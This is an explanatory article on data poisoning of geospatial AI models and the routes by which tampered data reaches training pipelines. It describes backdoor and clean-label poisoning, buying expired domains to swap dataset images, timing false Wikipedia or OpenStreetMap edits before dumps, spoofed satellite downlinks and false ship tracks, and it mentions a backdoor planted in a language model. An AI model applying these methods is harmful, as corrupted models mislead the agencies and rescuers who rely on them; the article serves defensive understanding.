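# Data poisoning and tainted third-party datasets in the training of GeoAI models

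## What GeoAI models learn from and what data poisoning is

GeoAI is machine learning applied to data tied to places on Earth, such as satellite images, maps and records of movement. Governments and companies use it to map buildings, estimate harvests, track forest loss, follow ships and look for military equipment. A GeoAI model learns from examples, and the people who build it rarely produce most of them. They download images from space agencies, buy more from commercial operators, take outlines from public maps and start from models trained by another laboratory. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of such training material to change what the trained model does.

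### The inputs

Most of the images are optical. A sensor on a satellite or aircraft records the sunlight that the ground reflects, often including wavelengths the eye cannot detect, and the result looks more or less like a photograph. Optical sensors cannot capture the ground in darkness or through cloud. Radar instruments can, because they send out microwaves and record the echoes, but their images are grainy and hard for an untrained person to interpret. Someone checking a dataset by eye will probably catch a doctored optical image more easily than a doctored radar one.

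Maps mostly come as vector data, which stores points, lines and outlines as coordinates, each with a description attached. A building, for example, is a closed shape with the tag "building". Position reports are the timestamped locations that ships, aircraft, vehicles and phones transmit.

Labels tie these inputs to an answer. A label might mark one tile (a small rectangular piece of a larger image) as containing a building, or mark every pixel in it as roof or not roof. The reference labels that engineers use to train or test a model are usually called ground truth, though only some come from field visits. The rest come from older maps or from experts looking at images. Labels are also scarce. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundation Models in Remote Sensing* that marking large areas pixel by pixel takes a great deal of labour and money. Builders therefore often use labels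 made by others.

### One model, from satellite to map

Suppose a disaster agency wants a model that maps buildings. The agency is invented, but the sequence of steps is typical.

A satellite records a region and transmits the raw readings to a ground station. The operator corrects them for haze and sensor tilt, matches each pixel to a position on Earth and publishes the image in an archive. The agency's contractor downloads thousands of images, converts them to a common resolution and cuts them into tiles. Annotators then draw a few of the building outlines. For the rest, the contractor lays a public vector map over the tiles and labels the pixels inside each building outline. If the map is offset from the image by ten metres, the labels will be too.

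A few thousand labelled tiles are too few to train a large model from scratch, so the contractor starts with a geospatial foundation model, which another organisation has pretrained on broad Earth data and which users can adapt to many mapping or monitoring tasks. Pretraining needs no human labels. Hong and colleagues describe two common methods. One trains the model to reconstruct images, and the other trains it to give similar internal descriptions to related images and different descriptions to unrelated ones. The contractor then fine-tunes the model by training it further on the labelled tiles. The contractor may leave the pretrained weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) unchanged and adjust only the final part, which turns internal descriptions into a map. It then tests the model on tiles held back from training and hands it over to the agency. After an earthquake,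 the agency runs the model on new images, and rescue teams use the output to decide where to look.

By then the satellite operator, the archive, the map's volunteers, the annotators and the foundation model's makers have all contributed to the model, but the agency has dealt only with its contractor.

Data poisoning can also affect models used on spacecraft. *Poison AI/ML Training Data*, an entry in a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains for security engineers, covers space missions that use models to classify images on board, screen for faults or help with guidance. Engineers train these models on the ground and upload them as routine updates. MITRE lists several places where an adversary could plant corrupt examples, including science archives, simulated scenes, test inputs, a spacecraft's housekeeping data, and the calibration and ground-truth products that the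 pipeline trusts. Errors in the ground truth are especially hard to detect because they can corrupt the test data as well as the training data, in which case a model that has learned the error scores well.

Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Building Privacy-Preserving and Secure Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models*, examine the risks at each stage of a foundation model's life. In pretraining they worry about privacy, since a model may memorise home addresses and disclose them. They raise privacy again for models in service, because users' questions pass through a central server and a crafted request might extract what the model has memorised or what a connected database holds. They see a risk of poisoning in fine-tuning, where someone could plant malicious instructions in the dataset that trains a model to follow requests. They see it also where developers keep improving the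 model from users' ratings, since a flood of misleading feedback might push it towards false geography or controversial geopolitical statements. As a check, they propose putting a fixed set of geographical questions to successive versions and saving the weights regularly. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Its omission of poisoned pretraining data is hard to justify, because the pretraining dataset is usually the largest one used and is too large to check by hand.

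### What counts as poisoning

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Hershkovitz (2026) stresses that a poisoner can succeed without breaking into the victim's code or network, just by changing what the model learns to trust. Hershkovitz reserves the term "model poisoning" for tampering with the weights themselves. Someone who downloads a pretrained model may be unable to tell data poisoning from model poisoning, since the weights often come without the training data.

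Poisoning happens before or during training, whereas evasion attacks the inputs to a finished model. The same technique can be used for both. In November 2021 the Finnish security company F-Secure published a threat analysis of a model that counts cars in satellite images of a shop's car park. Software usually shrinks a large image before the model receives it, and many shrinking methods give some pixels far more weight than others. By altering a limited number of pixels, the analysts made a 2048-pixel-wide picture of a full car park look half empty when shrunk to 256 pixels. If such pictures enter the training data, they poison the model, because a person labels the cars in the full-size version but the model trains on the half-empty one and learns to count wrongly. An adversary can also use the technique for evasion by altering a picture that a finished model is about to process, which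 makes that one answer wrong but leaves the model itself unaffected.

Honest error is harder to distinguish from poisoning. Maps go out of date, volunteers misplace outlines, and annotators mistake greenhouses for warehouses. These mistakes harm a model much as poisoning does, and the data can look identical because it doesn't record whether an error was deliberate. Honest mistakes also cluster, for instance in regions with few volunteer mappers, so clustering alone doesn't show that someone introduced the errors to serve an interest. The wider term "tainted dataset" is therefore useful because it covers any dataset that contains corrupted material, whether or not its supplier knows.

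### Three aims

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers on poisoning and sorts the attacks by the attacker's goal.

General degradation means the model makes more errors everywhere. The building model misses houses in every region, and its users either stop trusting it or, worse, keep relying on it. Hershkovitz considers this attack comparatively easy to carry out. It is also the easiest to notice, because ordinary testing measures overall accuracy.

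A targeted error affects one place or one class. For example, the model omits the buildings in a single valley, or maps aircraft hangars as barns, but otherwise works properly. Hershkovitz describes a variant that corrupts one slice of the data while the overall scores hold steady. In geographic data, a single area such as the valley can be that slice. If the valley accounts for one test tile in 500, failing on all of it lowers the model's measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and if it has no test tiles, the measured accuracy doesn't change.

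A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a pattern or an object. In the usual method, described by Cinà and colleagues, the attacker adds training examples that contain the trigger and carry the label the attacker wants, so the model learns a strong link between the two. For example, the model might label any building with a certain shape painted on its roof as bare ground. MITRE notes that for spacecraft, the trigger could also be in telemetry or radio signals. Hershkovitz worries most about triggers that occur only in wartime, such as markings on an adversary's vehicles, because no peacetime test would include them.

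A crude backdoor attack leaves mislabelled tiles in the training data, which a careful reviewer may find. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes only the images, and their labels still look correct. Researchers have planted working backdoors in models for satellite and aerial images under laboratory conditions.

### Three numbers

Experiments on poisoning report three quantities, including the poisoning rate and benign accuracy. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that an adversary has altered. If an adversary alters 200 tiles in a hypothetical training set of 10,000, the rate is 2%. Benign accuracy is a model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. If a model trained on clean data gets 920 of 1,000 ordinary test tiles right and the poisoned model gets 915, their benign accuracies are 92% and 91.5%, a difference that few engineers would investigate.

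Suppose an attacker adds the trigger to 300 other tiles that do contain buildings, and the poisoned model reports bare ground on 270 of them. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model errs as the attacker wants, is 270/300, or 90%. If the clean model would have missed the buildings on 15 of those 270 tiles anyway, 5 of the 90 percentage points are ordinary error. A study that leaves out the comparison with the clean model therefore overstates the attack's effect.

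A success rate means little without its definition, because studies define success differently. A study may count tiles, objects or pixels, and Hershkovitz uses the term for the overall loss of performance in attacks that aim at general degradation.

As rules of thumb, Hershkovitz gives attack success rates that frequently exceed 90%, accuracy on clean inputs within about 1% of the original, and poisoning rates often under 5–10%. Expressing the amount of poison as a percentage may be misleading for very large models. Hershkovitz cites an experiment by Anthropic and others in which 250 malicious documents, about 0.00016% of the training text, were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model with 13 billion parameters. If image models behave the same way, adding clean data would not dilute the poison much. However, the experiment used text, so the figure may not apply to satellite tiles.

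### What an adversary controls and knows

NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In GeoAI, capabilities depend largely on who the attacker is. A volunteer map editor can change only labels, while someone who paints a roof or parks a dummy aircraft on a runway changes only what the images show. A company that sells finished datasets controls both within its share of the data. The location of that share may matter more than its size, because a supplier of 2% of the world's tiles could be the only source for one province. The most exposed customer is one who outsources the whole training job. Cinà and colleagues treat this as a separate setting, in which the customer can still check the model's accuracy on data it has kept back but cannot control how the model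 was trained.

Their scheme divides the attacker's knowledge into three parts: the training data, the model and the inputs on which the attacker wants errors. An attacker who knows everything is a useful worst case. One who knows less can collect similar data, train a substitute model and design the poison against that. Under fairly mild conditions, the poison often also works on the target model. Cinà and colleagues add that some attacks work only if the attacker knows in advance which inputs they want the model to get wrong.

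A GeoAI adversary is unusually well placed on that last point. A missile base stays where it is, and its owner can photograph it from above as often as it likes. Public archives and openly released foundation models also make it easier to build a good stand-in for the target model. The adversary is less likely to know private details, such as which tiles a contractor selects or how it filters labels, but even some of these can be discovered. F-Secure judged that an attacker could often guess how a system resizes its images, or work it out by testing a public service.

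### Who would want this

The military motive is the best documented. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target*, a Lawfare article, that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy, which could have profound consequences for civilian users of data. They write that the US military already uses the Maven system for tasks including targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting comparable tools. A state that can make an opponent's model overlook its launchers can hide many of them at once, whereas camouflage has to be applied to each vehicle.

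Hershkovitz lists the possible results of poisoning models that analyse imagery and radar: missed enemy forces, attacks on one's own side, and systematic misclassification of military assets. The memorandum also argues that errors in space-based sensing are almost impossible to check, so a poisoned satellite classifier might run for months undetected. This seems right for objects in orbit and territory that nobody can visit, but it is too strong for most of the Earth's surface, which other satellites also photograph and people can visit.

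Military writers in both China and the United States discuss data poisoning openly. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a doctrine, set out in the Chinese military's newspaper, that includes slipping corrupted examples into an opponent's data. It also recounts an exercise in which decoy guns drew the fire of a force with AI-assisted targeting. The decoys fooled an already trained system through its inputs, so the exercise is not evidence of poisoning. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, urged the United States to poison adversaries' training data covertly. Conti also warned that the country is exposed because it relies on open, commercial and foreign datasets, and that models trained on contaminated terrain data might misread a battlefield.

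There is less evidence about civilian motives. F-Secure named two suspects in its car-park case: a rival of the firm that sells the counts, and a rival of the shop where the cars are counted. It thought the same reasoning applied to models that measure deforestation, land use or shipping. Other motives have to be inferred. A company that clears forest illegally would gain from a model that maps fresh clearings as old farmland. A commodity trader could profit from a biased crop estimate, and a policyholder from a flood model that exaggerates damage in one district. Most of these people have easier options, such as forging a document or bribing an inspector, and poisoning is slow and may miss its target. It becomes attractive mainly where people use a single model for years to make decisions about many places.

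Hershkovitz's longer list of actors includes hired proxies, disgruntled or recruited insiders, criminals, activists and hobbyists. It covers who could poison data in general, but has little about who has tried it on maps.

### The public record

None of these works reports a confirmed, deliberate poisoning of a deployed GeoAI model. MITRE's entry lists no incident, and F-Secure called its own attacks theoretical. Cinà and colleagues say that poisoning already happens in practice, but their examples are chatbots that picked up offensive language from users, a search engine's autocomplete and wrongly tagged pictures in an image search. Hershkovitz presents four cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, a demonstration by researchers on web-scale datasets, a Russian-linked network that seeded Wikipedia with propaganda, and a laboratory study of drug doses. Two are research, and none is geospatial. The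 closest public case for GeoAI is probably the vandalised label for New York City that reached commercial maps in 2018. It corrupted the map people saw, but it isn't known to have affected any trained model.

The lack of documented attacks is only weak evidence that none have happened, because a successful targeted attack looks like ordinary error, and a military that discovered one would have good reason to keep it secret.

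## How tampered map and image datasets reach a training pipeline

An attacker who stays out of the victim's network can poison a model only through material that its builder will later collect. Most poisoning research assumed that attackers could do this and studied what happened afterwards. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could get altered examples into datasets that people use. They found two ways, both of which depend on timing. The attacker can change the contents after someone has checked them, or make changes that someone copies before a moderator can check them.

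GeoAI builders get outside data from lists of web links, periodic copies of public databases, repositories and mirrors, data sellers, and people hired to label images. These sources differ in whom the builder must trust and how long the data can still change.

### Lists of links

The maintainers of many of the largest image collections publish only an index that pairs each picture's web address with a caption, and each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. One reason is storage, since the five billion pictures listed in a collection called LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes. Privacy and copyright are other reasons.

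The index of links and captions stays fixed after publication, but the owner of any listed website can swap a picture at any time before a user downloads it. Users therefore have to trust the maintainer, the developers of the download program and the owner of every listed website. Carlini and colleagues call the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer saw one picture and later users receive another under the same caption.

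Websites can also change hands, because operators rent their domain names and someone else can take over a name if the operator stops paying. After pricing the expired domains in ten datasets, Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have given an attacker control of roughly 40,000 pictures, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million pictures with captions. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the pictures, depending on the dataset. (A table in the same paper gives somewhat lower minimums, from 0.01% to 0.61%.) Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired, but even a new dataset could be exposed. COYO-700M's makers spent nearly a year gathering its links, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

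This kind of attack affects only people who download the pictures after the swap, so the researchers checked whether anyone still did. They bought six domains from each dataset, served no pictures and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the pictures the dataset listed on their domains and if those pictures made up at least half of its requests there. By this strict count, more than 800 downloads in six months could have included poisoned pictures.

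They then tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the set, left the captions unchanged and trained a model that matches images with text. An attacker cannot edit the captions, but can choose links whose captions already contain the right words. In 60% of attempts, the model assigned a chosen picture to the class the attacker wanted. A second test tried to make a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe, and succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. These rates count attempts on particular pictures, so they are not comparable with success rates for backdoors. The experiment used general web pictures, and a model trained on aerial images might be easier or harder to mislead.

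Carlini and colleagues looked for real cases of this attack by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions 3M, a set of 3.3 million pictures, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they checked only a few thousand of its more than four million domains with altered pictures, so this is weak evidence that no attack occurred. A changed file is also poor evidence of tampering, because owners often resize and re-save their pictures. In Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million pictures were still online in 2023, and 1.8 million of those files had changed since 2018.

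### What satellite datasets took from the web

Collections of general web pictures, such as LAION, contain very few images that show the Earth from above. In *SkyScript*, Wang, Prabha and colleagues (2023) identified about 726,000 satellite or aerial images in an English-language LAION collection of 2.3 billion pictures, or 0.03%. Some GeoAI training sets still take their image links from such collections. The clearest case is RS5M, a set of five million satellite and aerial images with English captions that builders use to train models that connect images with text.

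To build the RS5M dataset, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023, *RS5M and GeoRSCLIP*) searched the captions of 11 public web collections for phrases such as "aerial view". They found 6.1 million entries but could download only 5.2 million of the pictures. They removed damaged and duplicate files, then used two models to discard pictures that did not look like views from above, which left 3,007,809. The other two million images came from three existing satellite and aerial datasets, and a captioning model wrote the text for them.

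According to Zhang and colleagues' source counts, about 99% of RS5M's web pictures came from the LAION, COYO and Conceptual Captions families. The largest single source, LAION-COCO, took its pictures from LAION-2B-en, one of the ten datasets in which Carlini and colleagues found purchasable domains. If someone had swapped a picture before the RS5M team downloaded it, the replacement could therefore have entered RS5M. The team's filters would probably have kept a doctored aerial photograph, because they measured whether a picture looked like a view from above and did not compare it with its caption.

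The share of RS5M that an attacker could have tampered with by buying lapsed domains is unknown. Aerial pictures may sit on more stable websites than the average web picture. The sample entries on the dataset's page, *RS5M*, include links to Shutterstock and iStock, which are unlikely to let their domains lapse. But according to the same page, 880,354 of the captions contain place names, mostly of cities and countries. An attacker interested in one city could search the captions for its name and look only at the websites that host those pictures.

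The RS5M team now also shares the images as archive files on Dropbox and Baidu. The archives contain the images the team collected, even if the source websites have since changed. But the published metadata still list the original links, and anyone who rebuilds the dataset from those links will download whatever is there now, including any altered images.

### Periodic copies of a public database

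Wikipedia doesn't allow programs to harvest its live pages in bulk. It publishes complete copies at intervals, and people who train models use those. They depend on volunteers to remove false edits before each copy is made. Pages can change until they are copied, and any false edit still there at that point stays in the copy.

In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker makes a false edit just before the copying program reaches the page. A volunteer may undo the edit minutes later, but the published copy still contains it. The attack depends on timing, which Carlini and colleagues showed was predictable for Wikipedia. Copying of the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs worked through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an article copied nine hours into one run would be copied about nine hours into the next. The researchers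 could usually predict the copying time to within about 30 minutes. Because the true copying times were uncertain, they assumed that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the copy. About 32% of the reversions they studied had taken longer than an hour.

For each article, the researchers combined the chance that a false edit would arrive before the article was copied with the chance that nobody would undo it first. On average, at least 6.5% of the false edits would have ended up in the copy. The researchers used cautious figures for both chances, but they also picked the best timing with hindsight and left out limits on how fast one person can edit and bans on vandals. They calculated the figure from past behaviour and did not test it by making edits. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more exposed than the English one, and the worst figure was 25.3%. This was mainly because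 small editions take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when each article will be copied.

OpenStreetMap, the free world map that volunteers edit, has the same kind of gap. It publishes a full copy of its database about once a week and files of recent changes much more often. If someone draws a false road just before the weekly copy is made and a volunteer deletes it just after, that week's file still contains the road. A mapping company can remove the road from its own data by applying the later changes. The builder of a training set often works from a single copy and never updates it, so the false road stays in the training data.

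Carlini and colleagues did not study OpenStreetMap, so their 6.5% figure can't be applied to it. How long a false edit survives on OpenStreetMap probably depends on how many mappers watch the area. Central London has many, while a rural district in a poor country may have none for months.

Delaying publication is a simple way to reduce vandalism in a dataset. On the English Wikipedia, moderators had undone about 50% of the bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day. A publisher who held each copy back for a day and applied trusted moderators' corrections would therefore cut the surviving vandalism to about a fifth of what remained after five minutes. Someone building a map dataset can do much the same by taking last week's copy and applying the corrections made since.

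### Labels taken from OpenStreetMap

SkyScript shows how volunteers' edits become training labels. Wang and colleagues took their images from Google Earth Engine, a platform that hosts collections from space agencies, national mapping bodies and the satellite company Planet. They didn't collect images through web links, so the split-view poisoning described above doesn't apply. The text comes from OpenStreetMap, where volunteers give objects tags such as "surface: asphalt". The team used a model to pick out tags for features visible from above, joined them into short captions by fixed rules and matched them to images by their coordinates. This gave 5.2 million pairs, and the team kept the half in which image and caption agreed best, according to a general-purpose model.

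They chose the objects in two ways, one of which was much more likely to pick up an attacker's false object. For common features, they drew 400,000 random squares, each a hundredth of a degree on a side. That is about one in 1,600 of the squares that cover the globe, so a single false building would almost certainly have been left out. For rare tags that the random squares had missed, such as a type of burial mound, they requested every matching object in the world. A false object with a rare tag would have been selected if it was on the map when they ran the query and a suitable image existed. The team didn't announce the query in advance, so nobody could have timed an edit to it, but a false edit that volunteers had not yet noticed would have entered the dataset permanently.

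The agreement filter is a partial safeguard. It would probably reject a car park tagged "river", but it might accept an aircraft hangar tagged "barn". Wang and colleagues also checked 1,000 image–tag pairs by hand and found 96.1% correct. That is good for automatic labelling, but the sample is too small to detect rare poisoning. If an attacker had corrupted 0.01% of the pairs, a sample of this size would contain an average of 0.1 poisoned pairs, compared with 39 ordinary errors.

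*Vision-Language Modeling Meets Remote Sensing*, a 2025 survey, names public geographic databases as one of the two main sources for datasets like SkyScript, along with existing collections of satellite images. *LHRS-Bot* (2024) also matched volunteers' map data to satellite images, but used a language model to write the captions. *LHRS-Bot-Nova* (2024) confirms that the map data came from OpenStreetMap. Captions written this way are easier to read than a row of tags, but harder for a reviewer to trace back to a particular map edit.

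### The New York label of 2018

The vandalised New York label is the best-known example of a false edit that kept spreading after it was corrected. On 10 August 2018 an OpenStreetMap user gave New York City an antisemitic name and renamed several of its landmarks after neo-Nazi memes. According to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox*, other volunteers quickly reversed the edits and blocked the user. By then the edits were on their way to Mapbox, which combines OpenStreetMap with other sources and supplies maps to apps. Mapbox's system flagged the new city name on 16 August, but a human reviewer approved it by mistake. On 30 August it appeared in Snapchat, Foursquare, the bicycle-hire service Citi Bike and other apps.

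Mapbox's chief executive, Gundersen, published the company's account, *Zero tolerance for hate speech*, the same day. Gundersen writes that the name was public for four hours, starting at 8:30 UTC (4:30 a.m. in New York). Phones that had stored the map may have displayed it for longer. Mapbox fixed the label 57 minutes after a customer reported it, so the name had probably been public for about three hours before the company knew.

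Nelson A. de Oliveira of OpenStreetMap's data working group, quoted in TechSpot (2018), attributed the failure to old data. He said volunteers had promptly repaired the map 20 days earlier, but some companies were still using a copy from before the repair. Gundersen instead blamed a mistake in review. Mapbox had blocked the same user's other edits and quarantined this one, but a person then released it. The software had marked the change as significant because it affected a major label. It had not treated the ethnic word in the new name as a further risk, because that word is common in legitimate place names.

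Both explanations can be true. The old data gave the reviewer an edit to approve, but a careful reviewer would have rejected it. In Mapbox's account, Gundersen doesn't explain why the correction had not cancelled the edit before the name went public. The correction was already days old when the software flagged the edit, and almost three weeks old when the name went public.

On an average day, Mapbox's review system checked 70,000 map changes and blocked about 50 incidents of vandalism from OpenStreetMap. At least one person had to approve each review. After the incident, the company suspended the system that assigned these checks as small tasks, admitted that it had let one person become a single point of failure, and promised to have more than one reviewer check such changes.

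The case shows that a reversed edit can still spread widely, but this particular edit would have been a poor way to poison a model. A city's name isn't visible from above, and a process like SkyScript's is designed to discard such tags. An older prank described by TechSpot is a better model for an attack. In 2010 someone added a fictitious town called West Harrisburg to OpenStreetMap and drew its streets across farms and forests. A road-mapping model trained on that area would have learned to label woodland as road. Because the false streets weren't offensive, they were also less likely to draw a complaint like the one from a customer that led Mapbox to fix the New York label.

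### Repositories and mirrors

Many builders download a ready-made dataset from a repository such as Hugging Face, a website where researchers and companies share data and models. They have to trust the account that published the files, anyone who might gain access to that account, and the site itself. The contents can change whenever the account holder uploads something new. The change log for *RS5M* on the first author's account (Zilun, 2023) records deletions of data files and uploads of new ones on 16 October 2023. These changes are not suspicious, and the public log is an advantage of the site, but two teams that report training on RS5M without stating the version may have used different files. The same sites distribute pretrained model weights, which can also be poisoned.

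A mirror is a copy that another organisation keeps for convenience. The University of Massachusetts, for example, keeps a local copy of files from the research institute Allen AI for users of its computing cluster. UMass Unity's *Allen AI* page cites SatlasPretrain, a large satellite dataset, and gives a download date in 2024. Users of a mirror must trust its operator as well as the original publisher. A mirror that nobody updates protects them from later tampering at the source, but it also keeps any poisoned data that the publisher has since removed.

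Tainted data can also pass from one dataset into another with a different name. Carlini and colleagues noticed that few people download the billion-image collections whole, because they are mostly used to build smaller datasets. RS5M is one of these smaller datasets. A builder who uses a small, specialised dataset may not know which larger collections it came from, and so may miss a warning about one of them.

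### Bought data and hired labellers

Much satellite imagery is not on the open web. Wang and colleagues point out that companies, government agencies and intergovernmental bodies own it and often charge for access. A buyer has a contract and someone to complain to, but also has to trust the seller's suppliers, usually without knowing who they are. A dataset delivered on a disk can't change after delivery, but the seller can alter a subscription product at every update, and a service that sends images on request may send a different version the next day.

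Paid map data can include volunteers' work. In 2018 Mapbox, a commercial map supplier, drew on more than 130 datasets, including purchased restaurant listings, local government records and volunteers' contributions. The apps that displayed the false New York label used Mapbox's map, which included an anonymous volunteer's edit that created the label.

Labelling is often outsourced too. The client has to trust the firm, its workers and whoever checks their work, and labels can change at any stage from the first drawing to the last round of corrections. A dishonest or bribed labeller can enter false labels directly, without any of the techniques described above. How much damage one person can do depends on how the work is divided. *RS-MoE* (2024) describes RSICap, a dataset of 2,585 images captioned by five experts. If they shared the work equally, each captioned about a fifth of the images,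 a far larger share than $1,000 could buy in any of the web collections. Dividing the work among a large crowd would reduce each person's share, but workers who see only isolated tiles might not notice that other people's errors all fall in one valley. Having two people label each tile independently can expose a dishonest labeller who is working alone, but it doubles the cost.

Some labels that appear to be an annotator's work are copied from OpenStreetMap, a public map. Supervisely's *Satellite, DTM & OSM Downloader* (2026), an add-on for a commercial labelling platform, imports OpenStreetMap outlines as annotations. A client who pays for labels should therefore ask how many of them the annotators drew themselves.

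### What has changed since 2023

The maintainers of six of the ten web datasets have since published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that show whether a picture has changed. Carlini and colleagues also modified the most popular download program, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests they had logged, so that users can choose to check the hashes. This prevents split-view poisoning for those who do. Three large web datasets released after the first version of the paper came without hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the frontrunning weakness, but the paper doesn't report any change to the copying routine.

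Security researchers still consider the problem current. *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering poisoned samples out of image–text data, cites attacks on web-hosted datasets as a practical way to insert them.

GeoAI increasingly relies on data that nobody has checked item by item. A recent Chinese review, *Recent Advances in Remote Sensing Image-Text Retrieval Driven by Vision-Language Foundation Models*, describes a move from small, hand-labelled collections to image-text pairs that dataset builders gather from the web or generate automatically, such as those in RS5M and SkyScript. *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing* (2026), a survey from October, describes recent large-scale datasets such as RS5M as pivotal for training. RS5M and SkyScript both date from 2023, so any poison that entered them then could still be reaching new models.

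## False signals, staged scenes and synthetic satellite images

The attacks described so far alter a dataset, or the links and maps behind it, after someone has collected genuine observations. An adversary can also falsify the observations themselves by sending a false radio signal, staging a scene for a satellite to photograph, or generating a fake satellite image. Because these observations are new data, there is no earlier, correct version to compare them with.

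### Spoofed satellite downlinks

Many Earth-observation satellites send their data to the ground without encryption or any proof of origin. NASA's Terra and Aqua satellites do this so that scientists can run their own receiving stations. But a station cannot reliably distinguish the satellite's signal from a stronger imitation transmitted nearby.

Salkield, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Firefly*, examined what such an imitation could do to NASA's fire-alert service, which has users in more than 160 countries and relies partly on Terra and Aqua. They ran the processing software that NASA uses on archived readings of California from 2015, when real fires were burning, after altering the infrared values that the software uses to find hot spots. In one test they made false fires appear across the resulting map, and in another they made the real fires disappear. Erasing fires was easier, because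 the software checks that a new fire is plausible (it must not be on water, for example) but has no similar check for a missing one.

The researchers fed altered data straight into the software instead of transmitting it, so the experiment shows that the software would accept false readings, but not that an attacker could get them into a working antenna. They also reported no success rate. An attacker would have to be close to the station or aim a strong signal at it, and would affect only that station. Terra and Aqua data also reach 168 other stations, so someone who obtained the same scene elsewhere would get the true version.

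*Firefly* did not train a model on the false data. But if a team trained a model to forecast how fires spread, using the service's past detections as labels, an erased fire would teach the model that a burning hillside had not burned. A land-cover model would be less affected because its builders often combine images from many dates, so one false pass would have little weight. Models of fires and floods are more vulnerable because sometimes only one or two passes record the event.

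Salkield and colleagues list weather satellites from several countries that, like Terra and Aqua, have open or easily decoded downlinks, and they infer that Landsat 7, 8 and 9 are also unencrypted. They also list organisations that rely on such satellites, including Google Maps, a flood-tracking company and a company that values timber and carbon.

Operators have reported interference, but there is no public case of a forged image arriving this way. In Waterman (2023), *How Earth Observation Companies Stay Ahead of the Cyber Threat*, the radar-imaging company Capella Space describes radio interference with its GPS reception and imaging data. Such interference spoils an image, whereas the attack described in *Firefly* would produce a convincing false one.

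False data could also come from inside the satellite. Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar (2026), in *Silent Subversion*, used a NASA simulator to show that a compromised part from a supplier could feed false telemetry to the rest of the spacecraft. Although their test did not involve images, it matters for imaging satellites because digital signatures applied at capture would expose an imitation signal from the ground but not values that were already false when the satellite signed them.

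### False ship positions

Large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists to prevent collisions. Receivers on shore and in orbit collect the messages, and companies sell the resulting tracks, although nothing in the messages proves that they are true.

A ship's reported position can be false because someone made up the message. It can also be false because of spoofing, in which someone sends the ship imitation satellite-navigation signals and its working equipment reports the wrong position. Jamming is a cruder method that drowns out the real navigation signals, mostly leaving gaps or erratic positions.

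An early large-scale case of false vessel tracks came from a website that ran simulated sailing races. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes sailing boats that appeared far out in the Atlantic in 2019 and 2020, apparently within range of shore antennas that could not have received their signals. No boat had transmitted these positions; someone had uploaded them to a public AIS-sharing site, which passed them on to other data providers.

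The same analysts later found a more worrying case. In February 2021, nine Swedish naval ships appeared to be on manoeuvres, but the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. The analysts identified a pattern peculiar to these messages and searched a global database for it. They found suspect tracks for nearly 100 naval vessels, most of them American or European, over about 11 months. They had satellite images taken at the relevant times for 15 of the ships, and none showed a ship at the reported position. Images taken when the same ships were broadcasting normally always showed them at the reported position. This is strong evidence that the 15 ships' suspect tracks were false, but the evidence for the other cases is mainly the pattern. The analysts could not explain how the false tracks had entered the data.

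Commercial ships also give false positions, usually to hide where they are. Global Fishing Watch found strong evidence that four tankers did so in the Black Sea between January and May 2023, probably to conceal visits to Russian ports. SeafoodSource, a trade publication, reports that the most common false pattern among fishing vessels is a simple shift in latitude and longitude. Bergman's *AIS ship tracking data shows false vessel tracks circling above Point Reyes* describes another kind of error, in which ships thousands of miles away appeared to be circling near San Francisco.

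The war between the United States and Iran has made ships in the Strait of Hormuz difficult to track. Reports of satellite-navigation interference in early August were below their March peak, according to the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, the British office that monitors threats to merchant shipping. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reported that by mid-November, jamming was targeting the navigation systems of up to 1,000 ships a day. Other ships switch AIS off. In late September, JMIC (2026), a naval information centre, reported that independent tracking data showed only single-digit numbers of ships passing through the strait, while US Navy figures averaged about 30 a day.

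On 22 November a supertanker called the *Khat Shekan* appeared on some tracking sites, and by the next day it seemed to have passed the American blockade. According to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), analysts think the position was almost certainly false and the ship may not exist. It had no permanent registration number and no earlier voyages. MarineTraffic, which displayed the ship, concluded that someone had spoofed the signal. Several rival services never displayed it, so whether a fake ship enters a dataset can depend on which company supplied the tracks.

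### How a false position becomes a wrong label

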